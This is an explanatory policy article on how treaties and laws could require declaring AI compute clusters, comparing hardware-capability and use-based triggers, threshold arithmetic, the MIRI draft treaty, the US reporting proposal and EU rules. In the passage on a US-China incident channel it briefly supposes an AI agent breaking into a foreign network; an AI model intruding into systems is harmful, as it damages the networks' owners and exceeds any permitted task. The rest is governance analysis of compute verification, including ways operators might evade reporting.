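# Declaring AI Compute Clusters by Capability or by Use

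## What an AI cluster declaration is and what triggers it

An AI cluster declaration is a formal statement in which a state or company tells a treaty body or government what large computing clusters it has and where they are. Some rules would also require the state or company to say what the clusters do. Proposals to limit the development of advanced AI often start with these declarations, because nobody can enforce a limit on AI training without knowing where the training could take place.

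The drafters of such an agreement have to choose which clusters it covers. Suppose two companies own identical clusters. One uses its cluster to run a finished chatbot for the public, and the other uses its cluster to train a new and larger model, an activity the agreement restricts. The drafters can require both companies to declare, because either cluster could do the restricted work, or they can require only the company that is training to declare. The fact that makes a declaration compulsory is the *trigger*. Under a *capability-based rule*, the trigger is what the hardware could do, whatever it is doing at the time. Under a *use-based rule*, the trigger is what the operator uses the hardware for, such as a training run above a given size.

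"Capability" here refers only to hardware. Writers on AI more often use the word for what a model can do, such as write software or give advice on chemistry. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, uses it that way when it discusses the testing of AI systems. A capability-based rule ignores what any model can do, so it could require a weather service to declare a cluster that has never run a chatbot.

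### Chips, clusters and the work they do

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a newer and faster chip may count as several. A cluster is a group of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to share a single job. One data centre may house several clusters, and one cluster may extend over several halls. The company or agency that runs the cluster is the *operator*, and the party that checks its declaration is the *verifier*. The operator may not be the developer of the AI models, since cloud companies rent their chips to others and may know little about what those customers run.

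A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, uses such chips in several stages. In pre-training, the chips process a very large amount of text while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower data, such as sample answers, human ratings or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Inference is running the model to answer requests, with the weights fixed. The stages overlap because some post-training methods use inference to generate many trial answers, which software then scores to adjust the weights. A use-based rule therefore has to define which compute counts as training, while a capability-based rule has to define which clusters it covers.

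The same chips can do both training and inference, which is why there is a choice between declaring clusters by capability and declaring them by use. But the two kinds of work need different connections. During training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, whereas during inference a group of chips needs little more from outside than the users' text. Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using this difference in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of verification methods. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a link to everything else that is fast enough to serve text to users but too slow for the group to take an efficient part in a large training run. They also list inference-only chips among the things that governments would have to start developing early. Most clusters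 today have no such limits, but if most inference ran on hardware that did, a capability-based rule could leave that hardware out, and the two rules would cover much the same clusters.

### Counting computation

Agreements on AI need a unit for computation, and the usual one is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP counts operations done. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the rate at which hardware can do them. The two relate as distance relates to speed, and confusing them is an easy mistake, since a limit on training runs is normally in FLOP and a limit on clusters in FLOP/s or in numbers of chips. The link between them is:

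total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that the chips achieve over the whole period. It falls below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and because some fail.

The example cluster has 20,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak rate of 2×10^15 FLOP/s, and runs at 50% utilisation for 90 days. Its peak rate is 4×10^19 FLOP/s, and its achieved rate is half of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

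That result depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. The rate of 2×10^15 FLOP/s is for 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, an H100's peak rate is about half that, so the total for the same hardware also falls by about half. The table shows how much the result changes, using 10^26 FLOP as an illustrative limit on a training run.

| Precision | Utilisation | Total in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
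|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 50% | 1.6×10^26 FLOP | 58 days |
| 8-bit | 30% | 9.3×10^25 FLOP | 96 days |
| 16-bit | 50% | 7.8×10^25 FLOP | 116 days |
| 16-bit | 30% | 4.7×10^25 FLOP | 193 days |

A 90-day run exceeds the limit in only one of the four rows. If an agreement sets a threshold in FLOP without specifying the precision, operators can therefore pick whichever convention keeps them below it. Negotiators could instead count chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The example cluster provides 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days at any precision. But negotiators would then have to agree how many H100s each other chip model is worth, and that ratio also changes with the precision.

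The last column gives the *conversion time* for a cluster that starts out on permitted work, which is how long it would take to complete a restricted training run after switching. The figures leave out the days engineers would need to set up the new job. Under a capability-based rule, conversion time is the main reason to care about a cluster that is only serving a chatbot.

The formula also shows why the two triggers require different evidence. An inspector can establish the number of chips and their peak rate by walking through a building and reading labels, but needs logs or measurements to establish past utilisation and running time. Even exact values for all four terms would not reveal the cluster's purpose, because an equally busy cluster of the same size running a chatbot would also perform 1.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

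### What a declaration is for

A declaration is only the operator's word, and a party that intends to cheat will lie in it. It is still useful because it gives inspectors and intelligence services a specific account to check against other evidence. Suppose an operator declares the example cluster at a certain site. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need about 14 megawatts at full load, and the other equipment and cooling might double that. If the local utility's records show the site drawing 60 megawatts, the operator has to explain the difference. Without a declaration, the same records would show only that somebody runs a large data centre there.

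Scher and Thiergart place self-reporting at the start of their scheme for the same reason. The verifier first establishes where the AI chips are, either from the parties' own reports and physical inspections or by monitoring chip factories. Inspectors then count the chips on site and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. The verifier rules out sites that could not support a large training run and checks that the others are not conducting one. For that check they describe *compute accounting*, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and both see whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. Compute that no verified workload accounts for is *unexplained compute*. If the verifier could confirm 30 million of the example cluster's 43.2 million chip-hours, the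 other 13.2 million would amount to about 4.8×10^25 FLOP at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, roughly half of the illustrative limit.

This approach starts with hardware and then turns to use, while the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one that starts with use. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and computing suppliers would check the notification before granting access. At first, the duty would apply only to large training runs, to spare smaller organisations. The Board's approach is much less burdensome, but it relies on suppliers to recognise large training runs that customers choose not to report.

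Neither source treats self-reporting as sufficient. The Board states that it "does not replace the need for external oversight", and Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater would probably be a state with ample resources. Both still give declarations an early role, largely for practical reasons. The Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification devices to take a few years to develop and install widely, and it suggests starting with tamper-resistant digital records, self-reporting or both. Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspections could begin immediately, while most of the other methods they survey need years of research.

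The choice of rule also affects what counts as a violation. A large undeclared cluster violates a capability-based rule whatever it was computing, but under a use-based rule inspectors must also show that it was training. Negotiators can reduce this difference with a *rebuttable presumption*, a rule that treats a fact as true until the affected party proves otherwise. For example, the rule could presume that undocumented computing was training.

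States have a reason to resist declaring clusters at all, because even basic facts such as a cluster's location or size may reveal other things of strategic value. The Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". A list of a country's largest clusters would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. The objection applies most strongly to capability-based rules, which put more sites on the list, but a use-based declaration reveals something more sensitive about each site, which is that a frontier model is being trained there.

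### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it includes everything the rule requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same terms for states' declarations of their nuclear material. If an operator declares 20,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 26,000, the declaration is incorrect. If inspectors count 20,000 but the operator has another 20,000 in an unlisted warehouse, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

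Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by visiting the listed sites. These visits cannot show that it is complete, because anything missing from the list is somewhere else, so the verifier also needs information that does not come from the declaring party. Scher and Thiergart would get it mainly by tracking chips through the supply chain, and would rely less on searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a search for a single enormous building could miss it. The supply chain is narrow, with one company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblowers as likely to be an effective source.

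Supply records can partly verify that a country's declarations are complete. Suppose that manufacturers and customs offices have recorded deliveries of 100,000 H100-equivalents to a country, but its declarations add up to only 80,000. The government must account for the missing 20,000, which is the size of the example cluster, perhaps by showing that chips have failed or left the country. Smuggling weakens this check because smuggled chips don't appear in any record of deliveries to the country that holds them.

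Subtracting declared chips from delivered chips works as a check only under a capability-based rule that covers nearly all AI chips. Under a use-based rule, operators declare only the clusters that are training, so they can lawfully leave the country's other chips off the list. A gap of 20,000 chips could be an undeclared training cluster or an ordinary chatbot service, and delivery records cannot settle which because they do not record training runs. A separate register of all the hardware would supply the missing check, but the parties would then have a capability-based declaration as well. High thresholds also weaken the check, because every cluster below the threshold adds to the legitimate difference between deliveries and declarations.

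### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No treaty in force appears to require states to declare their AI clusters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes international compute-based reporting as a model that computer scientists are discussing. The two governments whose participation would matter most have opened talks about AI risks, but the talks have so far covered other topics.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump and President Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,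 2026). An analysis from the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out three directions for that meeting, none of them compute declarations: common standards for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a wider set of countries in the discussion.

An incident channel, like a declaration rule, needs a trigger, but its trigger is an event that has already happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A notice that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network doesn't give the other side a baseline of clusters, and a cluster that causes no incident would never be reported through the channel.

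Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, the two sides would cooperate more on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that they announced no major breakthrough. The most specific result was an understanding on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the talks that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement contained this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

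udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the follow-up dialogue for 27 November, but it remains unclear from press reports whether it took place or what it produced. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Few observers expect these meetings to lead to binding limits soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump has said he opposes any global regulation of the technology. Meanwhile, Washington is restricting compute on its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent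 in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same article, Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they can still buy while China tried to build its own. If that continues, foreign sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's AI chips, and checking whether a Chinese declaration is complete will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

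## Rules that count installed capacity

Delivery records can show that a declaration is incomplete only if the rule counts hardware, so the drafters of a capability-based rule have to define which hardware it counts. The definition needs a unit of capacity, a test for which chips form one cluster, a threshold above which operators must declare, and a procedure for changing the numbers.

A rule can measure installed capacity in chips, operations per second, memory or electrical power. A chip count is the easiest to check, but it treats a new chip like one from five years ago. Operations per second corrects for that, provided the rule accounts for numerical precision. US export controls on chips do this with Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number processed. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989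 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the multiplier halves, so the TPP hardly changes.

Rules can group chips into one cluster by location (the same building), bandwidth (links faster than a stated rate) or common control (the same owner or operator). An operator can evade a rule that uses only one of these criteria by moving half the chips across the street, fitting slower cables or selling some servers to a subsidiary. The rule is harder to evade if chips that meet any of the three criteria count as one cluster.

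The best way to judge a threshold is by the conversion time of a cluster just below it, since the verifier may know nothing about that cluster. The right threshold changes as AI methods improve, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run as separate violations. Satellite images, electricity data and customs records can help find a data centre that breaks a limit on size, networking or location. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors would also need chips that log their own activity in order to detect an unauthorised training run inside a data centre.

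### Designed for AI, able to do AI, configured for AI

Drafters also have to decide which chips count, and three tests are easy to confuse. A chip is *designed for AI* if its maker built it mainly for AI work. It is *able to do AI* if it could train or run AI models at a useful speed, whatever its maker intended. It is *configured for AI* if it is installed, connected to other chips and loaded with the software it needs, so that it could start AI work now.

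Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 graphics card for video games, but it has about a third of an H100's capacity by TPP, and people train models on it. An H100 in a sealed box is designed for AI and capable of running it, but nobody has configured it for anything.

The ability test best fits the purpose of a capability-based rule, since conversion time depends on what the chips could do after a change of use. It is also the vaguest test, because almost any processor can train a small model slowly. The configuration test is the easiest to evade, because an operator can change the result by unplugging cables.

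### The MIRI draft: more than 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and has since revised it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits AI training and monitors nearly all AI chips.

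The treaty's central term, "covered chip cluster", means a set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s. The revised text also covers any set with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between separate servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify, as would "every supercomputer".

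The draft defines AI chips as chips designed for AI, plus other hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They would require monitoring of any cluster above the threshold that someone could configure for AI, so in practice the test is whether hardware can be used for AI rather than whether it was designed for it.

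Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must give the coalition's technical body a register of its covered clusters. The register lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The state must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The register does not include workloads, which the draft leaves to a separate article on monitoring. The example cluster, with 20,000 H100-equivalents, is 1,250 times the threshold and would have to be on the register.

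Besides a declaration, the draft requires the clusters to be housed in declared facilities open to inspection. A large data centre could stay where it is under private ownership, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s mainly to fit their limits on training, which require monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^24. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s achieve about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. They would need about 7 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small undeclared cluster could easily break the monitoring rule but could break the prohibition only slowly. Cost also mattered, because 16 H100s sold for around $500,000 in mid-2025 and few private individuals would own that many.

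The other main reason was detection. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower figure would be even harder to enforce, though they would let the technical body reduce it to 8 if necessary.

On this account, states must declare clusters much smaller than those that others could find. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and one of 100 in about four months. Satellite images and power data are unlikely to reveal clusters this small, so the rule depends on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

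#### Is 16 too low?

One reader objected online that the proposal's threshold is much stricter than necessary. The reader pointed out that the largest training runs used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years, so the reader suggested 64 as the limit.

The drafters replied that they start from a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than the largest runs use. They also count 8-bit operations, which doubles the speed the reader assumed for each chip. On their figures, 64 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about six months. The two sides disagree mostly about how much training is dangerous, which in turn determines the size of the cluster. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives two reasons for a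 low limit: algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect, and existing models are already very capable.

The allowance for better algorithms is also smaller than it looks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and at that rate a tenfold improvement takes about two years.

A better argument for loosening the draft is that its memory limit could cover cheap equipment. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes a training cluster of two desktop computers that Nvidia sells for AI work, joined by a 200 Gbit/s cable with eight times the bandwidth the draft sets as its limit. In four days the pair trained a language model with about 900 million weights on 5.2 billion tokens (fragments of text). On the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about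 3×10^19 FLOP, about 1/350 of the draft's monitoring limit.

Each of these desktops has 128 gigabytes of memory, which its AI chip shares with its main processor. If that memory counts, eleven of them in one room would be a covered cluster, although their combined speed is only about a tenth of the threshold. At the launch price of about $4,000 each, they would cost $44,000, which a small laboratory or a determined hobbyist could afford. The drafters added the memory limit to make it harder to spread an illicit training run over many small groups of chips. Requiring chips that qualify by memory to also meet a minimum speed would serve that aim with less effect on small users.

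### The 2024 US proposal: 10^20 operations per second

The US government proposed a much higher threshold. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful AI models and large clusters. The department's proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), had two triggers, and meeting either would have been enough:

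- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which is a use-based trigger;
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on a network faster than 300 Gbit/s, which is a capability-based trigger.

Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter, including about anything they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

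The example cluster falls below the cluster trigger, since reaching 10^20 would take 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or about 100,000 at 16-bit. The proposal didn't specify a precision, so a company with 60,000 H100s could have calculated that it was above or below the trigger, depending on which precision it used. The proposal did exclude the higher speeds that chip makers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

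The two triggers also left a gap, because a cluster too small to be reportable could still carry out a reportable training run. At 50% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days, and the example cluster would do so in 58 days. The government would have heard about the example cluster only if the operator planned such a run and admitted it. If the operator said that the cluster was serving a chatbot, no declaration would have been due.

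The rule appears never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau does not seem to have issued a final version. The legal power to collect such information came from the Defense Production Act, which the revocation left in place. The Bureau had already used that power in January 2024 to run a mandatory survey of companies developing large models or planning to.

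### The EU duty: 500 kilowatts

One European Union reporting duty depends on installed capacity, though its purpose is to save energy. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators must report each year on any data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. They report figures such as electricity and water consumption, waste heat and renewable energy use to a European database, but do not have to disclose what the computers are working on.

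An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500 kilowatts could power at most about 700 of them, and fewer once the rest of each server is included. The example cluster's chips alone need 14 megawatts, 28 times the threshold. The duty would therefore reveal that the site has a large data centre and roughly how much electricity it uses. It would not show whether the data centre held AI chips or a bank's ordinary servers, because it includes none of the three tests for AI.

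The duty shows that a regulator can require reports on capacity without asking about workloads. It has a serious gap as a model for an arms control declaration, because it exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

### Hard cases

A weather supercomputer is a hard case because it may have little or nothing to do with AI. An older machine with conventional processors might perform 10^16 operations per second on the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing. Its TPP would be 10,000 trillion × 64 bits, or 640,000 in the usual units, about the same as 40 H100s. This overstates its usefulness for AI, because AI training does not need 64-bit precision. The MIRI draft would still cover the machine if its processors count as hardware that someone could repurpose. Its 10^16 operations per second are far below the US threshold.

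Newer weather computers often use the same kinds of chip as AI companies, so a capability-based rule is easy to apply to them. A weather service with 2,000 H100s could switch them to AI training and reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. The MIRI draft would put the machine on the register without anyone having to assess the service's claim about its purpose. The US proposal would not cover it, because 2,000 H100s are only a twenty-fifth of its threshold.

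The texts also differ on chips in storage. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in boxes in a warehouse. Under the MIRI draft, they are a covered cluster because they are in the same place, even though no cable connects them. The US proposal covered only machines on a fast network, so it would not have covered the boxed chips until the company planned to assemble them within the next six months. The EU duty does not cover them because they are not installed. A capability-based rule that leaves out stored chips is easy to defeat, because a state could buy the chips, declare nothing and build the cluster just before it broke the agreement.

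The executive order's interim definition covered only machines in a single data centre, on a network faster than 100 Gbit/s. The Bureau's version dropped the single-data-centre requirement but raised the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Under that version, six sites with 10,000 H100s each would have formed one reportable cluster if 400 Gbit/s lines connected them, at least at 8-bit precision. With 200 Gbit/s lines, they would have been six separate clusters, and the operator would have had nothing to declare.

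The MIRI draft sets a far lower speed and would also cover slower links if the sites work on the same jobs. That last condition depends on use, so if three sites with 12 H100s each have only a slow connection, a verifier cannot tell whether they are one cluster or three without knowing what the sites are computing.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that this gap is growing because new training methods need much less communication between sites. Developers can therefore spread one run over several clusters or even many volunteers' computers. Kryś and colleagues warn that this makes training harder to detect and shut down, and that it encourages compute structuring, their term for splitting a run so that each piece falls below a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares structuring to splitting bank deposits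 to avoid money-laundering checks, and warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

The same paper discusses a more radical objection from Mueller, a critic of compute governance, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". Governing it would therefore require controlling distributed computing in general, which he regards as unrealistic. The objection is strongest against rules that identify a cluster by its network, because developers can change the network, and weaker against rules that count chips, because few companies can make them. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls to remain relevant. It is still unclear whether training with little communication can keep up with the largest centralised runs.

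The last case is a cluster with several owners. Suppose four American companies each own 15,000 H100s in one data centre, all on the same fast network. At 8-bit precision the whole cluster exceeds the US threshold, but each company's share does not. The US proposal required any person who acquired, developed or came into possession of a large cluster to report it, but had no rule for adding up shares. Each company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

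The MIRI draft avoids this problem because the state makes the declaration and chips at the same location count together. However, this means unrelated owners can become part of one covered cluster. Three university research groups with one eight-chip server each would cross the threshold if their laboratories were in the same building. A common-control test could exclude such groups, but it would also give cheaters a reason to divide ownership on paper.

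### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A threshold counts operations, but the danger it is meant to limit depends on what those operations can produce. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a cluster one-third the size can do the same job in the same time a year later. After *t* years, the cluster that matches the original threshold has shrunk to:

original threshold ÷ 3^t

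| Years since the threshold was set | Cluster equal to the original 16 H100s | Cluster equal to the original 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 16,700 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1,850 |

The example cluster's 20,000 chips would match the original US threshold after about ten months. After three years, a single H100 could do what 16 did when the MIRI limit was set. Scher and colleagues likewise conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as hardware.

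The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of average progress at once. A threshold reviewed yearly would be out of date for months after such a jump, and the verifier might not know it had happened.

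As chips become faster and cheaper, more companies, universities and hospitals own clusters above any fixed threshold. The Bureau expected its rule to cover a growing number of companies and noted that updating the thresholds could limit that growth. Regulators who want to spare ordinary users will therefore tend to raise a threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

The procedure for updating the thresholds determines whether they rise or fall. The US proposal would have left the thresholds to the Commerce Secretary. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either government could therefore veto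 a reduction, and the old threshold would return after 30 days.

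## Rules that depend on how the compute is used

Most universities and hospitals whose clusters exceed a fixed size limit would have nothing to declare under a use-based rule, because few of them will ever train a frontier model.

The drafters of a use-based rule have to settle four things:

- the activity, such as training an AI model;
- the quantity of computation that triggers the duty;
- the unit or period over which use adds up, such as one training run, one model or half a year;
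- the party that must know the total and report it.

Choosing who should report is hard because no outsider sees everything. Suppose a cloud company owns the example cluster and a start-up rents all of it for 58 days. The cloud company knows how many chips the start-up reserved and how much power they drew, but it may not know whether the start-up trained one large model, trained forty small ones or ran a chatbot. The start-up knows what it did, but has a stronger motive to understate it.

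### Declaring training runs in advance

A War on the Rocks article from August 2026 sets out what it calls "a deliberately demanding reference case" for the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any AI training run that used chips covered by the agreement and exceeded a specified amount of computation. These runs would remain legal as long as the country declared them and allowed monitoring.

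Such an agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting that progress. According to the article, the agreement is plausible only if both governments expect any lead in AI to be small and temporary. A government that thought a lead would be decisive would lose by giving warning, and better monitoring would not persuade it to agree.

National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any later alteration. A joint secretariat would compare reports drawn from these records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if they did not match. So although the rules depend on how compute is used, checking compliance would still require a list of hardware.

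A rule based on use also requires a good deal of sensitive information. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network and what the workload is. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Even a series of totals alone could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The article proposes monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what information left the site, but it describes this approach as unproven against a determined state.

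Article IV of the MIRI draft treaty requires a state to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, estimate its size, and give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. The treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

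The draft also sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, mainly because of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and no treaty could recall the copies, so the draft limits how much further training anyone may do.

The example cluster would pass the 10^22 FLOP limit in about eight minutes, the 10^23 limit in under an hour and a half, and the 10^24 limit in 14 hours. A report sent the next morning would arrive after the violation was over, so limits this low are of little use unless approval comes before the run.

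The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. If each restart counted as a new run, a developer could repeatedly train for 9×10^21 FLOP, save the weights and start again from there, passing 10^24 FLOP after 112 rounds without having to report a run. Inspectors would surely call this a single run, but the draft should make that explicit, for example by adding up computation for each model.

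### Laws that add up computation by model

The EU AI Act already counts training compute by model. Its main threshold is 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, at which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

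California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

Both states use the threshold to determine which companies must publish safety information and report serious incidents. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither state requires developers to declare a training run or a cluster, so the two laws give treaty drafters a definition of a large model but no system for finding out who is training one.

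The deadline for notice matters too. The example cluster would cross a limit of 10^26 FLOP on day 58. If the rule required notice within two weeks of crossing, the operator could wait until day 72 to report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes making notice due when a developer commits resources to pre-training. For a rented cluster, that might be the day the developer signs the contract.

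### Reports from cloud providers

A rule can also rely on the company that supplies the chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how cloud providers could report the compute that each customer uses. They are writing about US export controls, which could later limit how much compute foreign cloud providers sell to certain customers.

The provider would calculate each customer's total FLOP from billing records and logs of which customer had which chips. If it could not measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or estimate one from power consumption. It would report the totals twice a year to the US government or an approved auditor. Avellar and Grunewald consider this fairly intrusive, so they suggest limiting it to customers in high-risk countries that exceed a set number of chip-hours.

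The totals would not separate training from inference. To learn what the compute is for, Avellar and Grunewald would have customers declare their line of business and intended workloads, and have auditors check those statements against company registers and annual reports. They consider this check weak on its own, because a front company with a plausible business would pass.

Customers could also split their use across providers. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s from each of two providers and trains one model on all 20,000 for 58 days. Each provider would report 5×10^25 FLOP, and neither report would show the full 10^26. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

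Fixed reporting periods create a similar gap even with one provider. If the developer starts the 58-day run 29 days before a period ends, each of the two reports will show only half of it. A rolling total of the most recent six months would close this gap.

The five rules differ in what they add up and in who has to report:

| Rule | What adds up | Limit | Unit or period | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
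| War on the Rocks reference case | Training | Left open | One run, before it starts | Laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators |
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Training | 10^22 FLOP to report, 10^24 prohibited | One run, before it starts | The state |
| EU AI Act | Training | 10^25 FLOP | One model | The developer |
| California SB 53 | Training | 10^26 FLOP | One model, with later changes | The developer, on safety and incidents only |
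| Avellar and Grunewald | All compute supplied to a customer | Left open | Half a year | The cloud provider |

### What counts as training

Four of these rules depend on the word "training", which may or may not cover many of the things developers do with a cluster. The most detailed official guidance on what counts as training is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to apply the AI Act.

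For most models, the guidelines define training compute as only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers must instead count all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

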